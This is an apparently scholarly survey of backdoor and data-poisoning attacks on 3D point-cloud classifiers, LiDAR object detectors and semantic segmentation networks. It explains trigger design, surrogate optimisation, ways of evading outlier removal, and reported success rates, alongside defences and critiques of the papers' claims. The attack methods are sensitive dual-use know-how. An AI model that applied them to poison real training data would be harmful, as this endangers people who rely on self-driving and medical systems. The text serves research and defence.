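Many of the networks in this research build on PointNet, published in 2017. PointNet runs each point x separately through the same small network h, which turns the three coordinates into a list of features. For each feature it keeps only the largest value found at any point, a step known as max-pooling, and a second network g works out the label from these maxima:

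f(X) = g(max{h(x₁), …, h(xₙ)})

A maximum does not depend on order, so the network gives the same label however the file lists the points.

Suppose three points have the values (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.3) on two features. The maxima are 0.9 and 0.7. Researchers call the first two points critical points because they supply these maxima. Deleting the third changes nothing. If an attacker adds a point with the values (0.3, 0.95), the second maximum rises to 0.95 and the label may change. Adding a point with the values (0.3, 0.5) would have no effect. A few added points can therefore change the label of an object with a thousand points, but only if they raise at least one maximum.

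Point clouds have no direct equivalent of a pixel patch. Every photograph of a given size has a pixel in row 3, column 5, and the attacker can overwrite it. But the fortieth point in a point-cloud file may lie on the leg of a chair in one file and on the back of a chair in another, and most of the space around the object holds no points. The attacker can instead add, delete or move points.

### A cluster of points beside the object

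Two teams published attacks on point-cloud classifiers in 2021, and each described its own as the first. Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, inserted a small cluster of points near the object. They preferred this to deleting or moving points because the same cluster can be placed beside every object and could come from a real thing, such as a ball carried by a pedestrian. The attacker contributes examples to somebody else's dataset without knowing anything about the victim's network or the rest of the data. The attacker takes objects from one source class, such as chairs, adds the cluster, and relabels them as the target class, which was "toilet" in one test.

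To choose the position, the attacker trains a surrogate model, a PointNet, on a small dataset of his own. He then looks for the position c that solves

minimise the average of d(c, X)

subject to: the average of p(t | X ∪ {c}) ≥ ε₀ + ε

Both averages are over the attacker's source-class objects X. The distance from c to the nearest point of X is d(c, X), and p(t | X ∪ {c}) is the probability the surrogate assigns to the target class t when a point is added to X at c. The average probability without the added point is ε₀, which is usually close to zero. The attacker thus wants the position closest to the objects, on average, where adding one point slightly raises the average probability of the target class.

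Xiang and colleagues set ε to 0.02, a rise of two percentage points, which is too small to fool the surrogate. The cluster only has to shift the surrogate's prediction toward the target class, because the victim's network later trains on relabelled examples containing the cluster and moves its decision boundary to fit them. A larger ε would put the cluster too far away for a sensor to capture it as part of the object. The attacker adjusts c step by step to reduce the average of λ·d(c, X) − log p(t | X ∪ {c}), raising the weight λ when the constraint holds, which pulls the cluster closer, and lowering it when the constraint fails.

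Users often clean point clouds with outlier removal, which deletes points that are unusually far from their neighbours or, in some versions, unusually close to them. To keep the cluster from being deleted, the attacker matches its spacing to the object's. The attacker measures each point's average distance to its four nearest neighbours, takes the median over the whole object, and chooses the ball's radius so that the cluster's own distances come as close as possible to that median.

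The researchers tested nine pairs of source and target classes. Seven came from ModelNet40, a standard collection of 12,311 computer-designed models in 40 categories, and two from KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded with real LiDAR. For each pair they tried four arrangements of points. One was an evenly spaced sphere with a fixed radius. The other three, a random sphere, a random ball and a half sphere, had matched spacing. The half sphere imitates the side of a ball that faces a scanner. They attacked PointNet, PointNet++, which first pools features over small neighbourhoods, and DGCNN, which links neighbouring points in a graph.

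On ModelNet40 they added 15 poisoned examples to 8,843 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 0.17%. On KITTI they added 30 poisoned examples to 1,800 clean ones. The attack success rate (ASR) was at least 87% in every case. Average clean accuracy on ModelNet40 stayed within about half a point of the unpoisoned network's or rose above it. In three attacks they examined more closely, eight poisoned examples were enough for an ASR above 80%. These rates count only triggered objects from the chosen source class, and making a trigger work on one class is easier than making it work on every class.

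The trigger's position had a large effect on the attack success rate (ASR). Xiang and colleagues repeated the chair-to-toilet attack at 50 random positions, all as far from the chairs on average as the optimised one. None matched the optimised position's ASR of 94.0%, and some were unreliable. The trigger's shape hardly mattered until they removed outliers from the test objects. On ModelNet40 with PointNet, the ASR of the fixed-radius sphere then fell from 91.9–95.0% to 2.0–63.0%, while every cluster with matched spacing kept an ASR of at least 81.0%. On the KITTI scans, even the fixed-radius sphere kept an ASR of at least 87.9%, so how well this filter works depends on the kind of data.

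The same study also tried adversarial examples, with 32 points placed to fool the surrogate and shown to an unpoisoned victim. These succeeded between 0% and 45% of the time on PointNet++ and DGCNN. Two networks may select different critical points from the same object, so one network's max-pooling may discard a point that changes the other's answer. Poisoning avoids this problem because the victim's network learns to respond to the cluster.

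### PointBA: a ball or a small rotation

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *PointBA*, treated the trigger as a spatial transformation. They store the object as a matrix X with one row per point, and compute

G(X) = (I − Diag(δ))XA + Diag(δ)B

The matrix A rotates the object, B holds the points of a second object, and each entry of δ is 0 or 1. Where an entry is 1, a point from B replaces the original point. If A leaves the object unrotated, the trigger is the second object, which in the experiments was a small ball making up at most 5% of the points. If every entry of δ is 0, the trigger is the rotation, which adds no points for outlier removal to find. The main tests used a rotation of 10 degrees about the z-axis.

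The label-changing attack works like BadNets. Li and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data in ModelNet40, its ten-class subset ModelNet10, and ShapeNetPart, which has 16 object categories. They trained PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and PointCNN, which adapts convolution to unordered points. The ball trigger had an ASR between 97.0% and 100% and the rotation trigger between 93.1% and 100%, so the abstract's "over 95%" slightly overstates the results. The clean-label version had an ASR of only 46.8% to 82.5%, and eleven of its twelve results were below 67%.

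This gap exists mainly because the network can recognise a table by its shape and ignore the ball, a usual weakness of clean-label attacks. To make the ball the easier clue, Li and colleagues also rotated each poisoned table by up to 25 degrees, searching for the angle at which a clean network's features for it differed most from those of other tables. On ModelNet10 with PointNet++, the clean-label ASR was 23.8% without rotation, 40.2% with a random rotation and 53.8% with the optimised one. The attacker rotates only the training examples and just adds the ball at test time.

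The size of the target class also limits the clean-label attack, because the attacker can alter only objects already in that class. Li and colleagues altered half of them. The ASR was 23.1% when the target was "bathtub", which makes up 2.7% of ModelNet10, and 64.5% when it was "chair", which makes up 22.2%. The relation is loose, since "nightstand" reached 59.6% with only 5.0% of the data. The label-changing attacks showed no such dependence and stayed above 95% for every target. The clean-label attacker also needs more access than Xiang and colleagues assumed, because he trains a clean network on the victim's dataset to find the rotations. He does not need the victim's exact architecture, though the ASR varies when the architectures differ. Poison designed with PointNet++ had an ASR of 68.1% against PointNet but only 38.3% against DGCNN.

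### Ordinary preprocessing as a defence

Developers commonly remove outliers from point clouds and randomly rotate training objects to help classifiers handle noise and different poses. These steps also work against the triggers of 2021, because outlier removal can delete an added ball and random rotation can make a rotated object look like any other training example.

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022) measured the second effect in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* by poisoning a dataset with a 10-degree rotation. The ASR fell sharply, from 97.5% with random training rotations of up to 10 degrees to 11.7% with rotations of up to 20 degrees, and was 3.4% with rotations of up to a full circle. With the wider ranges, clean objects with correct labels also appear at 10 degrees and beyond, so that angle no longer predicts the target label.

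The evidence on outlier removal conflicts. Li and colleagues found that it had little effect on their ball trigger, with the ASR dropping by about 8% only when the filter compared each point with 20 neighbours. When Gao and colleagues used the same type of trigger against PointNet++ on ModelNet10, outlier removal cut the ASR from 100% to 17.2%. Their ball made up 1% of an object's 1,024 points, or about ten points, and their filter deleted the 100 points most isolated from their 30 nearest neighbours. At least 20 of those neighbours must lie outside a ten-point ball, so the ball's points will tend to look isolated. With a ball at PointBA's upper limit of 5%, about 51 points, all 30 neighbours can lie inside it. This difference could account for much of the disagreement, though neither team varied ball size and filter strength together.

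Removing the trigger from the training data does not completely undo the poisoning. The network trained on ball-poisoned data had a clean accuracy of 93.2% without outlier removal and 84.4% with it. The filter removed the balls, but a tenth of the training objects still had the wrong label, and nothing now distinguished them from clean ones. These wrong labels probably explain most of the loss, because the same filter lowered the clean accuracy of the network poisoned with rotations by only one percentage point.

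### IRBA: bending the whole object

Gao and colleagues designed the imperceptible and robust backdoor attack (IRBA) to survive both kinds of preprocessing. It bends the object smoothly, in a way that random augmentation is unlikely to reproduce. The attacker first picks 16 anchor points spread across the surface, each as far as possible from those already chosen. For each anchor a, he rotates and enlarges the object around that anchor. With M as the combined rotation and scaling matrix, this moves a point x to

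T(x, a) = M(x − a) + a

He then blends the 16 versions of each point into one. The weight of each version is exp(−‖x − a‖² / 2h²), so nearby anchors count for more, and h sets how quickly an anchor's influence falls with distance. The main tests used a rotation of 5 degrees about each axis, a scaling factor of 5 and h = 0.5.

Rearranging the formula makes the effect clearer. If ā(x) is the weighted average of the anchors as seen from x, the new position is

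x̂ = Mx + (I − M)ā(x)

Because ā(x) varies from point to point, the object bends, and no single rotation can straighten it. If all anchors had equal weight, ā would be the same for every point, and the object would only rotate, grow and shift as a whole. Augmentation and normalisation could cancel most of that.

The researchers poisoned 10% of the training data and gave the poisoned objects the target label. On the same three datasets and four networks as PointBA, IRBA had an ASR between 90.5% and 99.2% without preprocessing. With outlier removal and random rotation of up to 20 degrees, its ASR was between 73.3% and 98.8%. Under the same preprocessing, the ASR fell to between 6.1% and 29.6% for the ball trigger and to between 4.2% and 14.8% for the 10-degree rotation trigger.

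They then added more augmentations for PointNet++ on ModelNet10. Each row below includes the steps in the rows above it, and all figures are percentages.

| Preprocessing during training | Ball ASR | Rotation ASR | IRBA ASR | IRBA clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 93.2 |
| Outlier removal | 17.2 | 98.6 | 97.2 | 92.9 |
| Rotation about the z-axis | 11.7 | 8.4 | 96.6 | 92.4 |
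| Rotation about all three axes | 28.9 | 13.7 | 72.4 | 89.9 |
| Random scaling | 7.0 | 6.5 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| Random shift, dropped points and jitter | 9.3 | 9.1 | 47.5 | 90.7 |

IRBA is much harder to remove than the earlier triggers, but "robust" overstates the result. Even without knowing about the attack, a defender who used all these ordinary augmentations would halve IRBA's ASR to 47.5% and lose 2.5 points of clean accuracy. That ASR is still dangerous if the attacker can try more than once.

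The researchers also tested a defender who knows the method and randomly bends the training objects. When the defender gave all anchors equal weight, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed between 89.2% and 98.1%. This is consistent with the rearranged formula, in which equal weights produce no bending. When the defender used the same distance-based weights as the attack but had to guess the other settings, the ASR ranged from 55.4% to 90.9%.

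Twenty people rated how likely a sample was to have been modified, from 1 (unlikely) to 5. The ball scored 4.8 or 4.9, the rotation between 1.7 and 2.8, and IRBA between 1.4 and 2.4. On ModelNet40, participants found the plain rotation less suspicious than IRBA.

### Newer triggers

Later attackers have looked for changes that fit the object's geometry more closely. *STONE* (2025) describes one attack that shifts points along planes tangent to the surface, and another that alters the object's frequency components, as frequency triggers do with images. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025) uses curvature to design changes to patches of the surface. STONE's own attack has several target classes, whereas earlier point-cloud triggers led to only one.

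Some triggers change how strongly points appear to reflect the laser, which LiDAR records along with their positions. According to *Information Blackhole* (2026), the attack SRBA alters this value instead of the point's position, so a defence that examines only shape cannot detect it. *Information Blackhole* itself is about networks that reconstruct point clouds, which return a shape instead of a class label.

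### Finding a backdoor made of points

Defences designed for images do not transfer directly to point clouds. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a trigger as a mask over pixels, which cannot represent a new point in empty space. Unlike pixel values, a point's coordinates also have no minimum or maximum. For many pairs of classes, no point added near the object changes the classifier's prediction, so the search may never find a solution to compare with the others.

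*Detecting Backdoor Attacks against Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) adapted the search. The defender has the finished classifier and ten clean objects per class, but no training data. For each class, the defender looks for the nearest position where adding one point changes the label of at least 90% of its objects, whatever the new label is. The most common new label becomes the suspected target. This requires one search per class instead of one per pair of classes.

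A nearby position is suspicious but does not prove an attack. Even a clean classifier may confuse two similar classes when a point appears in a particular place, which the researchers called an intrinsic backdoor. They found two signs that separate such cases from planted ones. The position in an intrinsic backdoor tends to lie close to objects of the target class as well, and the best position differs from one object to the next, whereas a planted trigger has a single position for all. They combined these observations in one score for each source class:

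r = w · r_t / r_s

Here r_s is the average distance from the position to the source objects, r_t is the average distance to objects of the suspected target class, and w, between 0 and 1, measures how well the shared position agrees in direction with the best positions for individual objects. A planted backdoor should give a small r_s, a larger r_t and a high w, making r unusually high. The defender fits a probability distribution to the scores not associated with the leading suspect, and raises an alarm if that distribution would produce a maximum as high as the suspect's less than 5% of the time.

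The detector flagged eight of nine attacked classifiers, identified the correct target in each, and flagged none of nine clean ones. It narrowly missed the ninth attack, at 5.4%. With the same threshold but only distance to the source objects, it would have missed two attacks and wrongly flagged four clean classifiers. However, all nine attacks used the team's own cluster on ModelNet40. Rotation and IRBA add no points, so they leave no cluster for the detector to recover.

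The detector also leaves its user with a classifier he can't trust. *CloudFort* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tries to get correct labels from a backdoored classifier without retraining it or using clean data. It divides the space around an object into eight regions and makes eight copies of the object, each missing the points in a different region. If the trigger lies in one region, seven copies still contain it and should get the attacker's label, while the eighth should get the true one. CloudFort repeats this with the cutting planes rotated 45 degrees about each axis in turn, giving 32 copies in four groups.

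CloudFort then uses voting rules to decide whether a trigger is present. If the copies disagree in at most two of the four groups, it accepts the classifier's original answer. It also accepts that answer if the copies disagree in three or four groups but produce many different labels, since random confusion is then more likely than a trigger. Otherwise it treats the input as an attack and chooses the label whose vote count is closest to four, because the true label should appear once in each group.

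Lan and colleagues tested CloudFort against the point-cluster attack on eight pairs of ModelNet40 classes. For seven pairs, the ASR was at most 14% on all three networks, and CloudFort restored the correct label for 75% to 100% of the triggered objects. For the eighth pair, where the trigger makes the networks label cars as plants, the ASR was 94% on PointNet, 76% on PointNet++ and 63% on DGCNN. They suggested that the classifier's features for cars and plants are too similar. Their evidence is a plot in which one car falls among the plants, but two further tests also fit the explanation, with an ASR of 6% when the target was "flower pot" and 18% when it was "bathtub".

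Clean accuracy with CloudFort was between 78.9% and 84.8%. Xiang and colleagues had reported 88.5% to 91.5% for the same three networks without an attack or a defence. The training details may differ, but the comparison suggests a loss of roughly six to twelve points, which is hard to reconcile with Lan and colleagues' claim that CloudFort preserves normal performance. The voting rules also rely on the trigger being in one region. IRBA bends the whole object, so each of the 32 copies would still contain most of the trigger.

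Two other defences also have limits, according to Lan and colleagues. PointCRT detects triggered inputs by comparing how stable the classifier's predictions are under different kinds of corruption, but it requires clean samples. PointGuard classifies many random subsets of the points and takes a majority vote. This provides a mathematical guarantee but often lowers accuracy on clean inputs too far for practical use.

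### From digital shapes to real sensors

Most of these results come from computer models of objects. In ModelNet40 and ShapeNetPart, researchers sample points evenly from each model's whole surface, and the objects all face a standard way. A LiDAR scanner on a car records only the surfaces in its line of sight, and a distant pedestrian may return very few points. Rotation triggers depend particularly on alignment. Real cars point in every direction, so a backdoor that responded to a 10-degree turn would either activate constantly by accident or disappear when the developer trained on cars in different poses.

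The KITTI experiment by Xiang and colleagues comes closer to real conditions because it uses real scans of objects. The researchers cut each object out of its scene and kept only those with at least 256 points, but they still added the cluster by computer. For IRBA, Gao and colleagues suggested that an attacker could 3D-print a bent object or feed false signals to the LiDAR, but they ran only digital experiments.

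The attacks closest to real driving target 3D object detectors, which place a labelled box around each object in a street scene. *Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) describes an earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues as the first on LiDAR detectors. That attack used a physical object as its trigger and also worked in physical deployment. *Mirage* also describes *MOBA* (2025), which uses materials that reflect the laser in a distinctive way. *BadFusion* (2024) attacks detectors that combine LiDAR with cameras. It puts the trigger only in the camera image and causes the detector to resize boxes or miss objects. All three attacks alter the training labels or boxes.

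Mirage is a clean-label attack on LiDAR detectors. Parsons and Li used a surrogate detector to design a cluster of 250 points that the surrogate detects as a car. They placed the cluster on one car in each of 16 KITTI training scenes, 0.5% of the total, and left the labels unchanged. They then fine-tuned the PointPillars detector on this data. When they put the cluster on pedestrians and cyclists, the detector missed the original object and detected a car nearby in 73% of cases on average.

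A control experiment tested how much of Mirage's success comes from the design of its trigger. A random ball of points, used in the same way in training and testing, made the detector identify pedestrians and cyclists as cars 42% of the time, so the optimised cluster added 31 percentage points to the success rate. But the random ball also made the detector lose the original object in every case, compared with 99% for Mirage, so the disappearances may be caused more by the large mass of extra points than by a backdoor. Running an unpoisoned detector on the same scenes would separate the two effects. The poisoning also lowered mean average precision, a measure that combines how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are right, by 6.1 points on clean scenes, a larger drop than most of the classification attacks caused.

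The researchers also tested a detector called SECOND, poisoning 10% of the scenes and loosening the criteria for success. The random ball succeeded more often than Mirage, 56.5% to 47.5%, when they counted low-confidence detections, but Mirage did better, 25.5% to 8.0%, when they required a confidence of at least 0.5.

Parsons and Li added the cluster digitally and left a physical test to future work. Such a test could be difficult because the cluster starts as a sphere two metres across, wider than a pedestrian, with points throughout its interior. A laser striking a solid ball returns points only from the side facing the sensor.

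## Semantic segmentation: changing the label of chosen pixels, 2021 to 2026

A semantic segmentation network assigns every pixel of an image to a class, such as "road", "car" or "person" in a photograph of a street. Self-driving cars use the resulting maps to find obstacles and drivable ground, and hospitals use them to analyse scans. Like a classifier, the network picks labels from a fixed list, but it picks hundreds of thousands of them for each image. An attacker can make it label every car as road, for example, while it still labels the buildings, trees and sky correctly.

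The attacks described here poison the segmentation network's training data. However, a backdoored image-compression model can also cause errors in a segmentation network that nobody has tampered with.

### Counting pixels

The simplest measure of clean performance is the share of pixels labeled correctly, but large classes such as road and sky dominate it. Researchers therefore prefer mean intersection-over-union (mIoU). For each class, they count the pixels that have that label in both the network's map and the correct map, then divide by the number that have it in either map. Suppose an image has 10,000 car pixels, and the network labels 9,000 pixels as car, 8,000 of them correctly. The intersection is 8,000, the union is 10,000 + 9,000 − 8,000 = 11,000, and the score for cars is 73%. The mIoU is the average of these scores over all classes, so a small class such as bicycle counts as much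 as road.

The attack success rate (ASR) also counts pixels. It is the share of the victim class's pixels that get the attacker's label when the trigger is present:

ASR = N_success / N_victim

Suppose the attacker wants the network to label cars as road, and the triggered test images contain 10,000 car pixels. The network labels 7,820 of them as road, 1,500 as car and 680 as sidewalk. The attack success rate (ASR) is 7,820 / 10,000 = 78.2%. The 680 sidewalk pixels count as failures of the attack, even though the network mislabels them too.

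A pixel-wise ASR of 78.2% does not measure how many objects disappeared. Suppose one nearby car covers 7,820 pixels and nine distant cars share another 2,180. The attack may have erased the nearby car and missed the other nine, or it may have removed most of every car and left ten fragments, any of which might still make a vehicle brake.

Researchers usually report two mIoU scores beside it. The first measures clean performance, meaning performance on clean images. The second uses triggered images and leaves out the victim's pixels to measure whether the rest of the map is still correct.

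### Replacing the whole map or one class

In *Hidden Backdoor Attack Against Semantic Segmentation Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) first applied BadNets directly. They added a trigger to some training images and replaced each one's entire label map with that of a single unrelated road scene. The backdoored network then returned that scene's label map for any triggered image. This image-level attack works, but anyone who compares the output with the input will see that they are unrelated.

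The fine-grained attack changes only the labels of chosen classes. The attacker defines a square table with one row and one column per class, where a 1 in row i and column j means that pixels of class i are relabeled as class j. If every 1 is on the diagonal, the label map stays the same. To turn people into palm trees, the attacker moves the 1 in the "person" row to the "palm" column. Each poisoned image then keeps its original labels except on the pixels that show a person.

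As the trigger, Li and colleagues used either a black line eight pixels wide, drawn on the image, or an object already in the scene, such as a wall. With an object trigger, the attacker changes only the label maps, not the images. The researchers tested three networks on ADE20K, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes. They poisoned about 10% of the training images when replacing whole label maps or relabeling every class as "wall", and nearly 20% when relabeling people as palms. The table gives the range across the three networks, in percent.

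| Attack | ASR with black line | ASR with object as trigger | ASR of clean networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map replaced | 96.9–98.8 | 63.3–70.2 | 8.9–13.5 |
| Every class becomes "wall" | 99.2–99.8 | 50.9–71.6 | 14.8–16.8 |
| "Person" becomes "palm" | 77.9–83.2 | 71.9–76.1 | 0 |

The most selective attack has the lowest ASR with the black line trigger, even at twice the poisoning rate. It is also the only attack whose successes cannot include pixels that really are wall and were already labeled correctly.

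Objects make weaker triggers than the line, and they also appear in ordinary images. When the trigger was a wall and the backdoor labeled everything "wall", the networks' pixel accuracy on clean images fell by 6.1 to 7.4 points. Many of those images presumably contained walls, which set off the backdoor by accident, as an innocent "wow!" in a film review can.

Li and colleagues also argued that defences like Neural Cleanse, which reconstruct a trigger for each possible target, would take too long. A defender would have to search every pair of classes for the fine-grained attack and every possible label map for the image-level attack. Searching every label map is certainly impossible, but searching every pair of classes is only slow, since a street dataset with 19 classes has 342 ordered pairs. The researchers did not run the defence.

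### Medical scans and movable targets

In segmentation, the trigger must keep the image aligned with its label map. A warp trigger can shift the edge of a tumour while the label map still marks the old edge. *FIBA* (2021), an attack on medical imaging, avoids this by adding the trigger to the image's Fourier transform. The transform describes the image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (strength) and a phase (position). The attacker mixes the trigger into the amplitudes and leaves the phases unchanged, which keeps the edges where they were. The attack worked on three medical tasks and applies to both classification and segmentation. Adding its trigger took about 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as adding a patch, blended or warp trigger.

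With the fine-grained attack, the attacker has to choose the victim class before training. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2023) removed this restriction in *Object-free backdoor attack and defense on semantic segmentation*. Their attacker places the trigger on an object at test time, and the network mislabels whatever object carries it. According to Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, this requires the attacker to reach the object. An attacker who wants to hide other people's cars, for example, can more easily put up a poster beside the road than put a sticker on every car.

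### The Influencer attack: a trigger away from its victim

In the Influencer attack, a picture of Hello Kitty on a wall or road makes the model label cars elsewhere in the scene as something else. To keep the attack practical, Lan and colleagues required that the trigger be a pattern anyone could print, that it not touch the pixels whose labels it changes, and that its position vary from image to image.

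The attack is possible because segmentation networks use context. A smooth grey patch could be road or the bonnet of a car, so the network uses the surrounding pixels to classify it. DeepLabV3, one of the networks tested, does this with atrous convolutions, which spread the weights of a filter apart. With two empty positions between neighbouring weights, a 3 × 3 filter covers a square seven pixels wide instead of three, still using nine weights. The network applies several spacings in parallel, so each output pixel depends on both fine detail and a wide area. PSPNet gets a similar effect by pooling features over large regions, and SegFormer, a transformer, does so by comparing distant parts of the image.

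The attacker pastes the trigger onto a single object, such as the sidewalk, in a share of the training images and relabels the car pixels in those images as road. The cars look the same as cars in clean images, so the network can fit both the clean and the poisoned labels only if information about the trigger reaches the car pixels. The network's context layers already carry information from one part of an image to another.

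Lan and colleagues improved this basic attack in two ways. The first is nearest-neighbour injection. For each possible position, they measured the distance from the trigger's centre T to the closest victim pixel p,

distance = min ‖T − p‖

and put the trigger where the distance was smallest. A nearby trigger is easier for the network to connect with the wrong labels.

Their second method, pixel random labelling, leaves the trigger's position random. In each poisoned image, the attacker also picks 50,000 pixels outside the victim class and gives each one the label of a random class found in the same image. Lan and colleagues argued that the network can reduce its error on these pixels only by taking account of what else the image contains, so it learns to use more distant context. Their comparisons partly support this. Giving these pixels a blank label or one fixed class weakened the attack.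 Random labels from the whole list of classes did raise the ASR once enough pixels had them, but they lowered accuracy more.

The main tests used Cityscapes, which has 2,975 training photographs of city streets. The trigger was 55 pixels wide and covered about 0.6% of each 512 × 1,024 pixel image. The table gives the ASR in percent for DeepLabV3. In the first four columns of results, the trigger is within 60 pixels of a car at test time.

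| Method in training | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned | 5% poisoned, trigger 120–150 pixels away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random position | 27.7 | 62.1 | 72.3 | 93.0 | 54.7 |
| Nearest position | 54.9 | 82.5 | 87.1 | 95.5 | 45.6 |
| Random position, scrambled labels | 66.9 | 92.5 | 95.1 | 96.8 | 90.8 |

A clean network mislabelled 0.13% of car pixels as road. The attacks lowered mIoU on clean images by at most 1.1 points from 73.6, and the other pixels in triggered images were still labelled almost as accurately as before.

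Training with nearby triggers makes the backdoor depend on the trigger being nearby. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the ASR of the nearest-position method falls from 54.9% to 9.4% as the trigger moves away, which is below the basic attack's 24.0%. Scrambled labels avoid most of this drop. An appendix gives a larger drop for the 5% setting, from 90.4% to 83.6%, but the ranking is the same. Combining the two methods doesn't help. At 5% poisoning, the combination had an ASR of 94.2% near the car and 46.3% far from it, probably because the network learned the easy nearby connection, and learning the distant one as well would have improved its training results little.

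Scrambling gives wrong labels to almost a tenth of the pixels in each poisoned image, which the ASR does not measure. These pixels are scattered across the label map, and a person who looked at it would probably notice them.

The trigger's design made little difference. At 5% poisoning, the basic attack had an ASR of 65.3% with a picture of an apple as the trigger and 62.1% with Hello Kitty. Size had a much larger effect. At 10% poisoning, the ASR was 73.2% for a trigger 55 pixels wide, 14.0% at 30 pixels and under 1% at 15 pixels. These networks could not learn a small square that had to affect objects elsewhere in a large scene, although classifiers can learn a trigger as small as a single bright pixel.

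### The printed trigger

Lan and colleagues also printed the trigger on a sheet 841 mm square and placed it on roads, trees and posts. They filmed each scene with and without the sheet and took 265 frames from the videos. The frames had no hand-made labels, so they used the output of a clean DeepLabV3 as the reference. They then counted the pixels that the clean network labelled as car and the backdoored network labelled as road.

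| Method in training | Digital ASR, 10% poisoned | ASR with printed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 72.3 | 60.2 |
| Nearest position | 87.1 | 63.5 |
| Random position, scrambled labels | 95.1 | 64.3 |

The backdoor survived changes in lighting, camera angle and apparent size. However, most of the improved methods' gains in digital tests disappeared on the street, where the advantage of scrambled labels shrank from 23 points to four.

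The 60% is also less certain than the digital figures. Consecutive video frames are nearly alike, so 265 frames amount to far fewer independent tests. The reference labels also seem to come from the recording without the sheet. If the camera stood in a slightly different place the second time, some pixels labelled as car at the car's edge would really show road and would count as successes. Running the clean network on the frames with the sheet would show how many, but Lan and colleagues do not report this.

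### ConSeg: making the false label fit its surroundings

Abbasi, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *ConSeg*, gave three reasons why segmentation is harder to attack than classification. The attacker has to change the labels of many pixels instead of one label for the whole image. The network combines features at several scales, which weakens the influence of a small local trigger. The network has also learned which classes appear together and where, and a car-shaped patch of road among parked cars conflicts with those patterns. They considered the third reason the main cause of earlier attacks' failures.

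ConSeg uses a real object as the trigger. The attacker cuts a motorcycle out of a training image using that image's label map, then pastes it into other images on an area that belongs to a single class. The attacker also pastes the motorcycle's labels into each label map so that the map still matches the image, then changes the victim's labels, for instance from rider to road.

The last step adds the missing context. The attacker finds the five classes that most often appear in the same images as the target. For road in Cityscapes, these are background, sidewalk, car, person and terrain. For each class, the attacker picks four random pixels inside the area formerly labeled rider and gives them that class's label. The algorithm changes labels within the victim's own outline, although Abbasi and colleagues describe this step as rebuilding the target's surroundings around the victim. Twenty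 pixels are very few in a 256 × 256 image, and far fewer than the 50,000 that Lan and colleagues scrambled.

The extra labels raised the ASR on every network tested. Going from a few co-occurring classes to five added a reported 8.75 points. However, the only baseline was unchanged labels. Twenty labels from randomly chosen classes would have been a better control, because some kinds of label noise had already strengthened a backdoor by themselves in the Influencer experiments.

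Abbasi and colleagues then ran three attacks on six network designs and three datasets, with 10% of the training images poisoned. The table gives the mean ASR over the six designs, calculated from each design's result. In these experiments, the Li attack uses an object as its trigger.

| Dataset | Li and colleagues' attack | Influencer attack | ConSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (streets) | 84.1 | 98.5 | 98.1 |
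| BDD100K (streets) | 80.8 | 87.7 | 97.6 |
| PASCAL VOC (varied scenes) | 85.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |

ConSeg's average lead over the Li attack is 14.3 points by this calculation, slightly less than the 15.55 that the paper reports. Its lead over the Influencer attack is 3.7 points, nearly all of it from BDD100K, and the Influencer attack did slightly better on Cityscapes. ConSeg's main advantage over the Influencer attack is therefore that it reaches a similar ASR with a trigger that belongs in a street scene. Three commercial chatbots, asked whether training samples looked backdoored, flagged 60% to 100% of the Influencer samples and none of ConSeg's.

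With DeepLabV3+ on PASCAL VOC, one ConSeg network had a clean mIoU of 33.8%, compared with 44.4% for the same design under the Influencer attack. The results include no unpoisoned network, so it is unknown how much each attack reduced clean mIoU.

Abbasi and colleagues also replaced the motorcycle used in training with others, including some from another dataset, and the ASR stayed between 94.1% and 94.5%. They counted this as a strength, since the attacker does not need the original motorcycle. But if the backdoor responds to motorcycles in general, any motorcycle parked in the street may trigger it.

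### BADSEG: six goals and a search for the trigger

Zhang, Tian and colleagues argued in *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) that earlier researchers had underestimated the threat because they had mostly studied one goal, making objects vanish into the background. Their framework, BADSEG, covers four coarse-grained attacks, defined by whether the classes involved are objects (countable things, such as cars or people) or background (surfaces or materials, such as road or sky). The table gives the results on BDD100K for three networks, PSPNet, DeepLabV3 and the newer ConvNeXt-T.

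| Attack | Change tested | ASR (%) | Loss of clean mIoU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object to object | Car becomes person | 90.9–93.7 | 0.6–8.4 |
| Object to background | Car becomes road | 91.0–94.3 | 0.1–2.7 |
| Background to object | Road becomes car | 95.9–98.4 | 0.6–9.1 |
| Background to background | Sidewalk becomes road | 90.5–93.2 | 0.4–9.8 |

Relabeling road as cars could make a vehicle brake unnecessarily, and relabeling sidewalk as road could send it towards pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues' statement that the attacks largely preserve clean performance is true of ConvNeXt-T, but PSPNet lost more than eight points in three of the four attacks, enough to make a user with a reference score suspicious.

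Two fine-grained attacks limit when the backdoor activates. In an instance-level attack, only the car carrying the trigger changes label. With one car targeted, the ASR was 89.3% for car to person and 90.8% for car to road. In a conditional attack, the trigger works only when another condition is also met. In the tests, the car had to be red. The ASR was between 89.7% and 99.2%, depending on the target and on how many poisoned examples met the condition. The researchers report no separate failure rate for blue cars with the trigger or red cars without it, although the attack is conditional only if the backdoor stays inactive in both cases.

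BADSEG chooses the trigger with a surrogate model, trained on data similar to the victim's. The trigger has five settings: shape, size, position, number of copies and opacity. Each has a short list of options, so ordinary gradient methods, which need smoothly varying quantities, do not apply. Zhang and colleagues used a technique called Gumbel-softmax, which temporarily replaces the choice of one option with a weighted mixture. If ξᵢ is the current probability of option i and Gᵢ is random noise, the weight of option i is

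ηᵢ = exp((Gᵢ + log ξᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((Gⱼ + log ξⱼ)/τ)

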